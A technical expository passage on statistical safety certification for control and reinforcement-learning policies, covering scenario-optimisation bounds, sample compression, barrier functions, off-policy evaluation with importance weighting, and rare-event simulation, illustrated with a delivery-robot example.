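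A single unusual scenario can make a design impractical. If a cyclist falls in front of the robot in one simulation, the engineers may get a braking distance so long that the robot hardly moves on a busy street. They might prefer to discard a few scenarios and accept a higher violation probability. But they can't simply apply the theorem to the remaining scenarios, because they chose which ones to drop after looking at the data.

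Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, describe the standard correction. If the engineers discard r scenarios and the final design violates all of them, then

Pr(p > ε) ≤ (r + d − 1 choose r) · B(r + d − 1; n, ε).

This bound holds for any rule for discarding scenarios, but the factor in front can be very large. With ten decision variables and ten discarded scenarios, the factor is 92,378.

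Romao and colleagues remove the factor by restricting how the engineers discard scenarios. The engineers solve the problem, remove a batch of d scenarios that includes the ones that determine the solution, and solve it again, as often as they like. Under a mild regularity condition, the bound is then B(r + d − 1; n, ε), which is exact for some problems. For ten variables, ten discarded scenarios, a tolerance of 0.01 and an error rate of 10⁻⁵, this bound requires about 4,490 scenarios, compared with about 6,230 for the standard correction. However, the engineers can't discard fewer than d scenarios at a time.

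With a single decision variable, the factor is 1 and the two bounds agree. Discarding the r situations with the largest minimum braking distances gives B(r; n, ε), the same result as sorting the costs of n episodes and reporting the one in position n − r.

### Counting the support constraints afterwards

Large problems often have far fewer support constraints than decision variables. Suppose a design has 1,000 decision variables and the engineers draw 2,942 scenarios. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, the 2008 theorem guarantees only that p is at most about 38%. If they solve the problem and find just ten support constraints, the theorem does not justify replacing d = 1,000 with 10 in the formula to claim p ≤ 1%.

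Garatti and Campi show why this is wrong in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, using an example where the design is a point in the plane that should be as low as possible while staying above a set of random curves. Most of the curves are V-shaped, but a small fraction q are U-shaped and always lie below the V-shaped ones. There is a single support constraint only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped curve. In that case the point is too low for practically all the V-shaped curves that the sample missed, so p is at least 1 − q.

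With q = 0.1 and 20 scenarios, p is at least 90% whenever there is a single support constraint, but the tempting formula gives an upper bound of 14% with 95% confidence in that case.

But the chance of drawing such a sample, with at most one V-shaped curve in 20, is about two in 10¹⁸. A procedure can be wrong every time this happens and still have a tiny overall error rate. *Wait-and-judge* bounds use this fact by limiting the chance that a problem has both few support constraints and a high violation probability. Before drawing the scenarios, the engineers fix a function U(s), where s is the number of support constraints, and the guarantee is Pr(p ≤ U(s)) ≥ 1 − δ over all possible samples. Among samples with s = 1, a 95% bound may therefore be right less than 95% of the time. Garatti and Campi prove that a guarantee conditional on s needs a prior, although a fairly rough one about the distribution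 of s is enough.

For the problem with 1,000 variables and ten support constraints, the wait-and-judge bound is about 1.2%. If the engineers had known beforehand that there could be at most ten support constraints, the bound would have been 1.0%, so waiting to count them loosens it only slightly.

Garatti and Campi, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, study a version that bounds p from below as well as above. They prove that both bounds approach s/n as the number of scenarios grows, and that the gap between them shrinks nearly as fast as 1/√n, the rate for ordinary error bars. The fraction of scenarios that support the design is therefore a good estimate of how often it will fail, even though the design satisfies every scenario in the sample and so has an observed failure rate of zero.

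These wait-and-judge results assume that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution, but they don't require convexity. The assumption usually holds for convex problems and often fails for nonconvex ones. It fails, for example, when two scenarios impose the same limit, so that removing either one leaves the solution unchanged but removing both changes it.

### Non-convex problems and sample compression

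Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, drop that assumption too. Without convexity, the number of support constraints can exceed d, and they draw a problem in the plane in which all six constraints are support constraints. They work instead with a *support sub-sample*, a subset of the scenarios that leads to the same decision as the full set. If the smallest one the engineers can find contains s scenarios, then with confidence 1 − δ

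p ≤ 1 − [δ / (n · (n choose s))]^(1/(n−s)) for s < n.

The proof is a union bound over subsets of the scenarios. If the decision produced from a given set of s scenarios has a violation probability above U, it satisfies the other n − s scenarios with probability at most (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ˢ. There are (n choose s) subsets of size s and n possible sizes below n, which gives the factor n · (n choose s). The decision can come from any fixed procedure, even one that doesn't find the optimum, provided its output satisfies every scenario.

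To find a small sub-sample, the engineers can remove one scenario at a time, solve the problem again, and leave the scenario out if the answer stays the same. This requires solving the problem n more times. The guarantee still holds if they stop early, but a larger sub-sample gives a looser bound.

Campi and colleagues tried this on a small control problem. A controller had eight steps to bring a system close to a target, and each input had to be a whole number from −5 to 5. They drew 1,000 random versions of the system and chose the inputs that minimised the largest final error. The best earlier theorem allowed for up to 511 scenarios in the sub-sample, too many to give a useful bound, but they found a sub-sample of three. At an error rate of 10⁻⁶, this meant the chance that a new version of the system would end up further from the target than any of the 1,000 was at most 3.9%. In 100 repetitions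 with fresh scenarios, the sub-sample had between three and seven members, and the bound was correct every time.

The union bound makes this result loose when s is a sizeable fraction of n. If a tenth of the scenarios are in the sub-sample, the bound stays above 30% no matter how large n gets, while wait-and-judge bounds, where they apply, approach 10%.

Learning theorists call this kind of argument *sample compression*. If a learner could have produced the same output from a few of its examples, the remaining examples work rather like a test set. Campi and colleagues give the example of a biologist who catches n insects and lists the species. One insect of each species would have produced the same list, so s is the number of species seen. With 1,000 insects, 11 species and an error rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is at most 7.7%. If every insect had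 belonged to a different species, s would equal n and the bound would be 1.

In ordinary neural network training, nearly every example changes the weights a little, so no smaller set reproduces exactly the same network, and the scenario approach can't give a useful certificate. In 2023, Dario Paccagnan, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti introduced *Pick-to-Learn*, an algorithm that trains a policy on only the scenarios it picks. It starts with an initial policy and tests it on all n scenarios. It then picks the scenario where the policy does worst, retrains on the picked scenarios only, and repeats this until the policy satisfies the constraint in every unpicked scenario. Running the algorithm on the picked scenarios alone, with the same random seeds, would pick them in the same order and produce the same policy.

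If Pick-to-Learn picks 50 scenarios out of 10,000, the formula above gives p ≤ 3.2% at 95% confidence. Bounds tailored to the algorithm are tighter. If the developer had fixed the 50 training scenarios in advance, the other 9,950 would have been an independent test set, and observing no violations on them would have given a bound of 0.03%. Most of the difference comes from choosing the training scenarios after looking at all the data. The method makes most sense when scenarios are scarce and retraining takes little compute, because every pick requires another round of training.

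### Fitting a barrier around a trained policy

Another way to avoid counting a network's parameters is to keep the policy fixed and fit a simpler *barrier function*, which assigns a number to each state of the system. The states with non-negative values form a region, which must contain every starting state and which the policy must never leave in a single step. The system then stays in the region forever, so the policy is safe if the region contains no unsafe states. The barrier function can have just a handful of adjustable parameters, however large the policy is.

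Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, fitted linear barrier functions with two or five parameters to policies for three simulated tasks: steering around an obstacle, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. They ran each policy for 10,000 trajectories, discarded those that broke the safety constraint, and fitted the barrier to the rest. The error rate was 10⁻⁵. For well-trained policies, they report that a trajectory is safe with probability at least 0.997, 0.824 and 0.984 on the three tasks. For policies with less training, the lower bounds were 0.333, 0.303 and 0.141. The constraint limited the total discounted cost to 20, and each step in an unsafe area incurred a cost of 5 or 10, so a trajectory could spend at least two steps there without violating it.

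These figures apply to whole trajectories, but the barrier function contributes nothing to them. With k violations and L = ln(1/δ), Singh and Easwaran compute the tolerance as

ε = [k + L + √(L² + 2kL)] / n,

which doesn't include the barrier's parameters at all. It is a simplified Chernoff bound for a fixed policy with k violations in n episodes, and it is valid for that reason. On the hill-climbing task, a figure of 0.824 implies that about 1,560 of the 10,000 trajectories were violations, and the Clopper-Pearson bound would have given about 0.828 with no barrier function. The fitted regions also don't exclude danger. For the well-trained hill-climbing policy, the region still included 9,433 of the sampled states that were in the unsafe area.

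In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) extend the method to policies that see only camera images. They compress the images with a neural network, fit a strict and a lenient linear barrier to the compressed states, and continue training from starting states that tend to lead into the gap between the barriers. Using 1,000 trajectories and an error rate of 0.001, they report a range for the violation probability before and after the extra training. The range fell from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 for the simulated Ant, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 for the cart and pole. After ordinary training for the same number of extra episodes, the upper ends of the ranges were 0.45 for the Ant and 0.43 for the cart and pole.

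The extra training may well have helped, but the ranges are not certificates, because the formula behind them is too optimistic. For a barrier with one parameter and no observed violations, it gives a violation probability of zero. Prashant and Easwaran derive the formula from a theorem that gives about 0.7% for the same case with 1,000 trajectories.

### From single steps to whole trajectories

Barrier functions do more work in Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They assume that the equations of motion are known and that only the random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, are not. A scenario is a single disturbance. The barrier is a polynomial with m adjustable coefficients, and it must satisfy the one-step condition at every state in the safe set under every sampled disturbance. This problem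 is convex, so the 2008 theorem applies with d = m. Wu and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition,

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

For 15 coefficients, a tolerance of 0.01 and an error rate of 0.001, this comes to 4,382 disturbances, while the exact binomial formula gives about 2,980.

Then, with confidence 1 − δ, a system at any state in the barrier's region stays in the region for one more step with probability at least 1 − ε. If the disturbances at different steps are i.i.d., it stays there for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, Wu and colleagues certify a probability of 0.951 for five steps in one example. Their region covered about 65% of the safe set, compared with 45% for a region that had to withstand every possible disturbance. In another example, a model of a jet engine, they found no region, even with ε = 0.99.

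A guarantee for every starting state in the region is stronger than a bound on p, which is only an average. But the guaranteed probability of avoiding a violation falls quickly as episodes get longer. A delivery robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 12,000 steps on a 20-minute trip. A violation probability of 0.001 per trip then requires a tolerance of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per step, for which the formula requires more than 500 million sampled disturbances. At the same confidence, the failure-free test requires 6,905 trips, or about 83 million steps, and it can be run without equations of motion.

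Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid this decay for some systems. They first use the known range of the disturbances, without any samples, to look for a *robust invariant set*, a set of safe states that the system never leaves under any disturbance in that range. They then use sampled disturbances to certify that, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, the system reaches this set within K steps without first leaving the safe area. After that it stays safe forever, so with ε = 0.001 and K = 25, the probability of permanent safety is at least 97.5%.

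Neither method has certified a large neural policy. The equations can include a fixed policy in principle, but the software can only find polynomial barriers. The largest system in the finite-time experiments had six state variables.

Wu, Ong and Xue also prove that a system with no robust invariant set will eventually leave the safe area with probability 1, wherever it starts. The proof assumes that the safe area is closed and bounded, the system's equations are continuous, and disturbances anywhere in their range can occur at every step. If a delivery robot can always meet a pedestrian who runs into it, its safety can be certified only for a limited number of steps or trips.

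## Can a policy be certified from another policy's data?

Most of the certificates so far require rollouts of the policy being certified, which is a problem if the policy might hurt someone during the test. Suppose the delivery robot has made 100,000 trips under an old policy, and its owner wants to know how safe a new policy would be before running it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses logged episodes to estimate the answer to such questions. The old policy, which produced the log, is the *behaviour policy*, and the new one is the *evaluation policy*.

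*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method with finite-sample guarantees for policies that make a series of decisions. The method takes data logged under another policy and an error rate δ, and returns a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward that holds with confidence 1−δ.

### Weighting the logged episodes

The new policy would make some of the logged trips more often than the old one did and others less often. To correct for this, the testers give each trip an *importance weight* w, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

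Let hₜ be everything that the robot has observed and done before it chooses action aₜ. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities, one for each observation, and the policy's probabilities, one for each action. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel:

w = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ | hₜ) / π_b(aₜ | hₜ),

where π_e is the evaluation policy and π_b is the behaviour policy. The testers therefore don't need to know how pedestrians behave, only how likely each policy was to choose each logged action. If the old policy waits at a crossing 80% of the time and the new one 50%, a logged wait multiplies the weight by 0.625 and a logged crossing multiplies it by 2.5.

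Let Z be 1 if an episode is a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected value of wZ over logged episodes is

E_b[wZ] = Σ Pr_b(episode) · [Pr_e(episode)/Pr_b(episode)] · Z = Σ Pr_e(episode) · Z = p.

The weighted average of the logged violations is therefore an unbiased estimate of the evaluation policy's violation probability. The last step requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action the evaluation policy might take, which is called the *support condition*. Otherwise the sum leaves out episodes that only the evaluation policy can produce.

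Suppose the old robot never drove through a certain car park, and the new policy does so on 5% of trips. The weighted average of violations leaves out every collision in the car park, so it is too low. The weighted average of safe trips also leaves out the safe trips through the car park, so it understates how safe the new policy is. This is why a lower bound on expected reward stays valid without the support condition, as Thomas and colleagues prove. In the example, the corresponding upper bound on p would stay at about 5% or more, however long the log is.

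### Long tails and clipping

Thomas and colleagues first tried ordinary concentration bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They scaled each episode's total reward to between 0 and 1, multiplied it by the importance weight, and averaged the results over 100,000 logged episodes of at most 20 steps. The average was 0.191. The largest weighted reward in the log was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion.

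Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both depend on the largest possible value. For a lower bound this caution is unnecessary, because a huge value missing from the log could only raise the true mean. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose a level c and replace every weighted reward X by Y = min(X, c). This can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. Applying the empirical Bernstein bound to the clipped values gives, with confidence 1−δ,

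E[X] ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are the sample mean and sample variance of the clipped values.

A high clipping level c makes the last term large, and a low one lowers the mean too much. In the mountain-car data, the best level was around 100, where the last term is less than 0.01. The theorem requires c to be fixed in advance, so Thomas and colleagues use a random twentieth of the episodes to predict the best level, then compute the bound from the rest.

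| Method | 95% lower bound on mean reward |
|---|---|
| Clipped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are vacuous because the reward is never below zero. Anderson's bound uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. It requires all episodes to come from a single behaviour policy, whereas the clipped bound can combine logs from several.

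Their other experiment used a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advert up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million logged visitors, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the old policy's average. With 5 million, it was 0.0803.

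Running the new policy would have been far quicker. If clicks are roughly independent, a normal approximation suggests that about 2,600 visitors would have been enough to raise the lower bound to the old policy's average. The advantage of using the log was that the new policy could be evaluated before any visitor saw it.

The advertising experiment also involved some peeking. Thomas and colleagues collected the extra 3 million episodes because the first bound showed only a small improvement, then computed a third bound after one million more. The error rate across the three bounds could therefore be as high as 15%.

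### From rewards to violations

A certificate needs an upper bound on the violation probability p, and clipping the weighted violations would make that bound too low. Testers can instead count safe episodes, compute a lower bound L on the success probability 1 − p, and report U = 1 − L as the upper bound. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) recommends this kind of reversal before weighting the outcomes.

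The reversal can require a lot of data, because safe episodes are so common. Suppose the old policy picks one of ten routes at random for each trip, and the new policy always takes the same one. A logged trip on that route has a weight of 10, and every other trip has a weight of zero. If there are no violations, the weighted average of safe trips is the average weight, which has a true mean of 1 but varies by chance from log to log. By a normal approximation, reducing the margin of error to 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 244,000 trips.

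There is a much cheaper way if the testers know that no weight exceeds some cap b. Let p_b be the violation probability of the behaviour policy. Then

p = E_b[wZ] ≤ b · E_b[Z] = b · p_b.

With b = 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the testers need to show that p_b is at most 0.001, which takes 2,995 logged trips without a violation. About 299 of those trips will have used the new policy's route, and a direct test would need the same number of violation-free rollouts.

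Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, prove that the gap between these approaches is not just due to loose inequalities. They consider one-step decisions where the testers choose among m candidate policies using the same log. Let ρ be the amount by which the safe candidate's violation probability is below the tolerance. On a family of hard problems, the number of logged decisions needed is of order

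- b·ε·ln(m/δ)/ρ² if the log records which action led to each failure
- b·(1−ε)·ln(m/δ)/ρ² if the testers keep only the weighted successes.

The second figure is larger by a factor of (1−ε)/ε, which is 99 at a tolerance of 0.01. A failure adds zero to the weighted successes whichever action caused it, so a summary that records only weighted successes loses the most important information, the weights of the failures. The proposed fix is to store two more totals for each candidate, the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights. Subtracting the successes' share from each total gives the testers the sums they need for an empirical Bernstein bound on the weighted failures.

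For a single policy and a log with no violations, the Bernstein bound is about 8.6b/n, whereas b times the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 3b/n. But the second bound counts every violation at the maximum weight, b, so the Bernstein bound can be much lower if the old policy's violations mostly came from actions the new policy avoids.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives a confidence band for the whole distribution of an episode's total reward. The policy's owner can use it to bound the probability that the reward falls below any level, even if she hasn't decided what counts as a violation.

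### Fifty decisions

The weight of an episode is a product, so its spread grows quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose the delivery robot passes 50 crossings on each trip. At each one, the old policy tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go or wait, while the new policy goes with probability 0.658. These policies aren't very different. The ratio at one crossing is 1.316 for going and 0.684 for waiting, and the mean of its square is 1.1. Since this holds at every crossing whatever happened before, the mean of w² is

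E_b[w²] = 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

The mean weight is still 1, so its variance is about 116. If the new policy never has a violation, the margin of error for its success probability falls to 0.01 when

n ≈ (1.645/0.01)² × 116 ≈ 3.1 million logged trips.

A direct test at the same tolerance takes 299 clean rollouts. Even with 3.1 million logged trips, a flawless policy would pass only about half the time, because the average weight is as likely to be slightly below 1 as above it. At a tolerance of 0.001, the figures become 2,995 rollouts and 310 million trips.

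The normal approximation is also optimistic. A logged trip on which the robot goes 25 times and waits 25 times has a weight of only 0.07, so the mean of 1 depends heavily on rarer trips with large weights. The cap doesn't help either. A trip on which the robot goes at every crossing has a weight of about 926,000, and if the testers multiplied p_b by that number, they would need about 277 million clean logged trips.

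A log of the old policy's trips can lack the information needed to certify the new policy. Suppose the robot overheats its motor and loses control on any trip where it goes at 40 or more of the 50 crossings. The new policy does this on 2.1% of its trips, over twice the tolerance. The old policy does it on about 12 trips in a million, so a log of 10,000 trips would have an 89% chance of containing none.

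The problem is worse when the new policy is deterministic. If it always goes, only one logged trip in 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, shows what it would do from start to finish. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that needing exponentially many trips can seem absurd, since a moderately large log of random actions may include every situation and action many times. If the robot's future depends only on its current state, testers can piece together the new policy's behaviour from parts of different trips. In the overheating example, this works only if the log recorded the motor's temperature.

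Without such structure, this data requirement can be unavoidable. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) studies how many logged episodes it takes to certify that a new policy is better than the old one, in environments and with policies that may depend on the whole history. Such a certificate may be enough for an owner who already accepts the old policy's violation probability.

Wang defines K* as the smallest relative entropy between the true distribution of logged episodes and their distribution under any environment where the new policy is no better than the old one. Only the environment varies, because the old policy's action probabilities are known. Any valid method needs at least ln(1/δ)/K* episodes on average. K* is at most the share of logged episodes that the new policy could have produced, multiplied by a factor that depends on how good the two policies are. If the new policy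 always goes, that share is one in a quadrillion.

Wang's certifier is a betting game like those used for confidence sequences. It bets on the weighted difference between the policies and places fair bets on which actions appear in the log. The fair bets offset some of the losses from chance variation in the weights. On small tasks that required memory, the certifier needed a median of 1.13 to 1.43 times as many episodes as the lower bound. Certificates in the style of the 2015 method and other fixed concentration bounds needed 9 to 52 times more episodes, or failed. Most of these tasks were small enough for a computer to list every possible episode, and Wang also gives a more conservative version for larger tasks.

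### What the alternatives assume

A *bootstrap* interval treats the log as if it were the whole population of episodes. A computer draws a new log of the same size from it at random, with replacement, and repeats the evaluation. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the 5th percentile of the results is the 95% lower bound on reward. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) calls such intervals "semi-safe" because they need much less data but have no finite-sample guarantee. In Thomas's experiments, bootstrap bounds were wrong about 5% of the time and sometimes more often, while the bounds with a finite-sample guarantee were almost never wrong.

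For rare violations, the bootstrap has the same flaw as the Wald interval. If the log contains no violations, none of the resampled logs will contain one either. Many bootstrap methods also divide by the total weight instead of n, which is called *self-normalising*. For a log with no violations, these methods estimate a success probability of exactly 1 in every resample, so their upper bound on p is zero.

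Self-normalising causes another problem in small samples. With one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the old policy's result. With a few episodes, the estimate is still biased towards the old policy's performance. In one of Thomas's tests on a grid-shaped maze, the old policy was better than the new one, and with few episodes the average "lower bound" was above the new policy's true performance. An owner replacing a safe robot with a riskier one would likewise overestimate the new robot's safety.

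*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) proves a finite-sample lower bound for self-normalised estimates of one-step decisions. It assumes that exactly one action is right in each situation, which suits classification better than driving, where several actions may be safe.

Developers can also use the old policy's log to build a model of the environment, then run the new policy in that model. This doesn't require importance weights or the old policy's action probabilities. Hanna and colleagues combined learned models with the bootstrap and got tighter bounds from less data than with importance weighting alone. But a model can be wrong where the log has few examples, and it will stay wrong even with unlimited data if the true dynamics are outside the class of models considered.

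Hanna and colleagues tested this by fitting the wrong kind of model to a task in which a simulated object moves between cliffs. The lower bound settled too low, which is the safe direction, but they warn that another wrong model could make it too high. They also derive a limit on the model's error, but it depends on the largest possible reward and is too loose to use as a correction. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related method for problems with a finite list of states, where a model can at least represent the truth. Lu and Yi's Bellman distributional certificate does give a finite-sample guarantee for such problems, if every state-action pair has enough data.

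**Doubly robust estimates.** These use a model to reduce the noise in the weights. For a one-step decision, let S be 1 if the outcome was safe, ŝ the model's prediction for the logged action, and ŝ_e its average prediction for the new policy's actions. The estimate from one record is

ŝ_e + w(S − ŝ).

When the predictions are good, the correction is small, so the weight has little effect. The correction also removes the error of bad predictions on average, provided the action probabilities are correct and the support condition holds.

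Suppose we treat each 50-crossing trip as a single decision, the model predicts that every trip is safe, and the log has no violations. Every estimate is then exactly 1, so the noise behind the 3.1 million trips disappears. But a violation with weight 926,000 would produce an estimate of about −926,000, and a finite-sample bound has to allow for such a trip even though none is in the log.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by limiting the size of the model's contribution so that no estimate can fall below a chosen level −k. A larger k narrows the bounds when the log is long but widens them when it is short.

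These bounds for one-step decisions are confidence sequences, so a developer can switch policies as soon as the evidence is good enough. The behaviour policy may change over time, but its action probabilities must be known. The bounds extend *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), which introduced betting methods for this problem.

The betting method doesn't require a cap on the weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial in which most patients have a one-in-five chance of getting a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Most weights for the treated patients are 5, but the cap is 1,000, so a bound based on the cap would be much wider than necessary. The betting method avoids this because a weighted success is never negative, so a large weight can greatly increase the gambler's wealth but cannot cause a large loss. If a 50-step trip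 is treated as a single decision, the guarantee still holds, but the bound is loose because most of the weights are tiny.

Bellman-based bounds avoid products of importance weights by using the relation between one step and the next. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the new policy. It must equal the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of Q at the next state and action. In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) keep every function in a chosen class that nearly satisfies this equation on the logged data, and report the lowest and highest expected rewards that these functions imply. Their method doesn't require knowing the behaviour policy, but it assumes that the true Q is in the chosen class. If it isn't, the interval can be wrong at any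 sample size.

The interval also shrinks slowly. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) note in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that its width falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Their own method has a finite-sample guarantee for logs made up of a few long, dependent trajectories. It requires finitely many states and actions, and both policies must keep returning to every state.

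Discounting makes either method awkward for certifying p. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 50 counts only about 0.6 times as much as one at the start, so the testers would have to enlarge the bound to allow for late violations.

Some guarantees in offline learning concern the data instead of the policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies the make-up of a training set after removing unsafe episodes, but this certificate doesn't bound the violation probability of a policy trained on that set. To bound that probability, the paper runs each policy for 100 episodes and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound, which can't be lower than about 3% with only 100 episodes.

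### Gaps in the log

Many logs don't record how likely the old policy was to take each action. Developers can estimate these probabilities from the log, but small errors multiply across the steps of an episode. If the estimated probability of each logged action is 2% too low, the weight of a 50-step episode is about 2.7 times too high. This inflates the weighted successes, so the policy looks safer than it is.

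*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimates the probabilities with classifiers and clips any ratio above 50. To avoid long products of ratios, it evaluates each turn of the conversation as a separate decision and makes no claim about the long-term value of a policy. Its intervals come from the bootstrap, so they are not certificates.

Other work predicts a range for a single future outcome. For one-step decisions, *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs ranges that, with a chosen confidence over the log, contain a chosen share of future outcomes. This guarantee has the same form as a certificate on p, where a violation is an outcome outside the range. The behaviour policy may be unknown. For longer episodes, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) proves an off-policy guarantee that holds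 only in the limit of infinite data and weakens as errors in the estimated weights grow.

*Hidden confounding* is harder to deal with. It occurs when something missing from the log affected both the action and the outcome. Suppose human operators drove the old robot by remote control. On one occasion in ten there was fast traffic, which the operators could hear but the log didn't record. They crossed 80% of the time when the road was quiet and 20% of the time when there was fast traffic. Crossing in fast traffic led to a collision one time in ten, and crossing a quiet road never did.

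A new policy that can't hear traffic and always crosses would have a collision at 1% of crossings. In the log, the operators crossed 74% of the time and had a collision at 0.2% of all crossings. Weighting gives an estimate of 0.002/0.74, or about 0.27%, which is just over a quarter of the true rate. More data would make the developers more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

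One response is to assume the worst about every unrecorded outcome. The operators waited 26% of the time, and crossing at those moments might have caused a collision every time, so the new policy's collision rate is at most 26.2%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) traces such bounds to the economist Charles Manski and develops bounds for sequences of decisions that remain valid under any amount of hidden confounding. These bounds need few assumptions but can be very loose.

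Developers can get a narrower range by assuming a limit Γ on how much the hidden factor changes the odds of an action. The operators' odds of crossing were 4 to 1 when it was quiet and 1 to 4 when it was busy, a ratio of 16. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that apply such a limit at every decision and compute the new policy's worst possible value under it. The developers can't determine the right Γ from the log, so they have to justify their choice from what they know about the operators.

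Randomising some of the decisions removes the problem. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers records of language model use in which hidden facts about users affect both which model they choose and how they judge its answers. It supplements the records with a small randomised experiment. The robot's operators could likewise toss a coin at some crossings to decide whether the robot crosses, but it would then sometimes cross in fast traffic, which the owner hoped to avoid by using the log.

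## Can rare failures be measured with fewer rollouts?

In a simulator, testers control the pedestrians, the weather and every other source of randomness. They can make dangerous events more common than in reality without changing the policy, then correct the estimated failure rate with importance weights.

### Making the simulator more dangerous

Suppose the delivery robot hits someone if and only if a pedestrian steps out without looking and the pavement is icy. The first happens on one trip in 10,000 and the second on one trip in 100. If these events are independent, p is 10⁻⁶, and ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

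The testers can instead make each event happen on half of the simulated trips. A quarter of the trips then end in a collision, and each collision has the weight

(0.0001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The weighted average is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, as it should be, and 300 trips are enough for a 10% standard error.

This works so well because the testers know what causes the collisions. Ideally, they would simulate only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single rollout would reveal p. But they would already need to know p to calculate the weights.

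The *cross-entropy method* approaches this ideal in stages. It needs a graded measure of danger, such as the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian, and a family of disturbance distributions with adjustable parameters. The computer runs a batch of rollouts, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, and adjusts the parameters to make those rollouts as likely as possible, taking their importance weights into account. It then draws the next batch from the new distribution. After enough rounds, failures are common enough for the testers to estimate p.

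*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied the method to driving policies. It produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous scenarios as ordinary sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. Long episodes are harder because the most dangerous disturbance depends on the system's current state. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer let the sampling distribution depend on that state and got more accurate estimates than older methods on four simulated systems.

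### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* keeps the natural probabilities and reuses the rollouts that come closest to failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea to 1951 and writes the failure probability as a product of conditional probabilities, each large enough to estimate by ordinary simulation.

For a robot with p = 10⁻⁶, the testers could choose five distances from the nearest pedestrian, each smaller than the last, with contact as the sixth level. They space them so that one trip in ten comes within the first distance, one in ten of those comes within the second, and so on. Then

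p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

The testers start with 1,000 trips, of which about 100 come within the first distance. They save the simulator's state at the moment each of these trips reaches that distance, then start 1,000 new runs from the saved states with fresh randomness. About 100 of the new runs come within the second distance. After six rounds, they multiply the six observed fractions.

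If the rounds were independent, 6,000 runs, most of them only parts of trips, would give a result with a standard error of about 23%. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million trips for the same error. The real error is larger because runs copied from the same trip share a history. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels.

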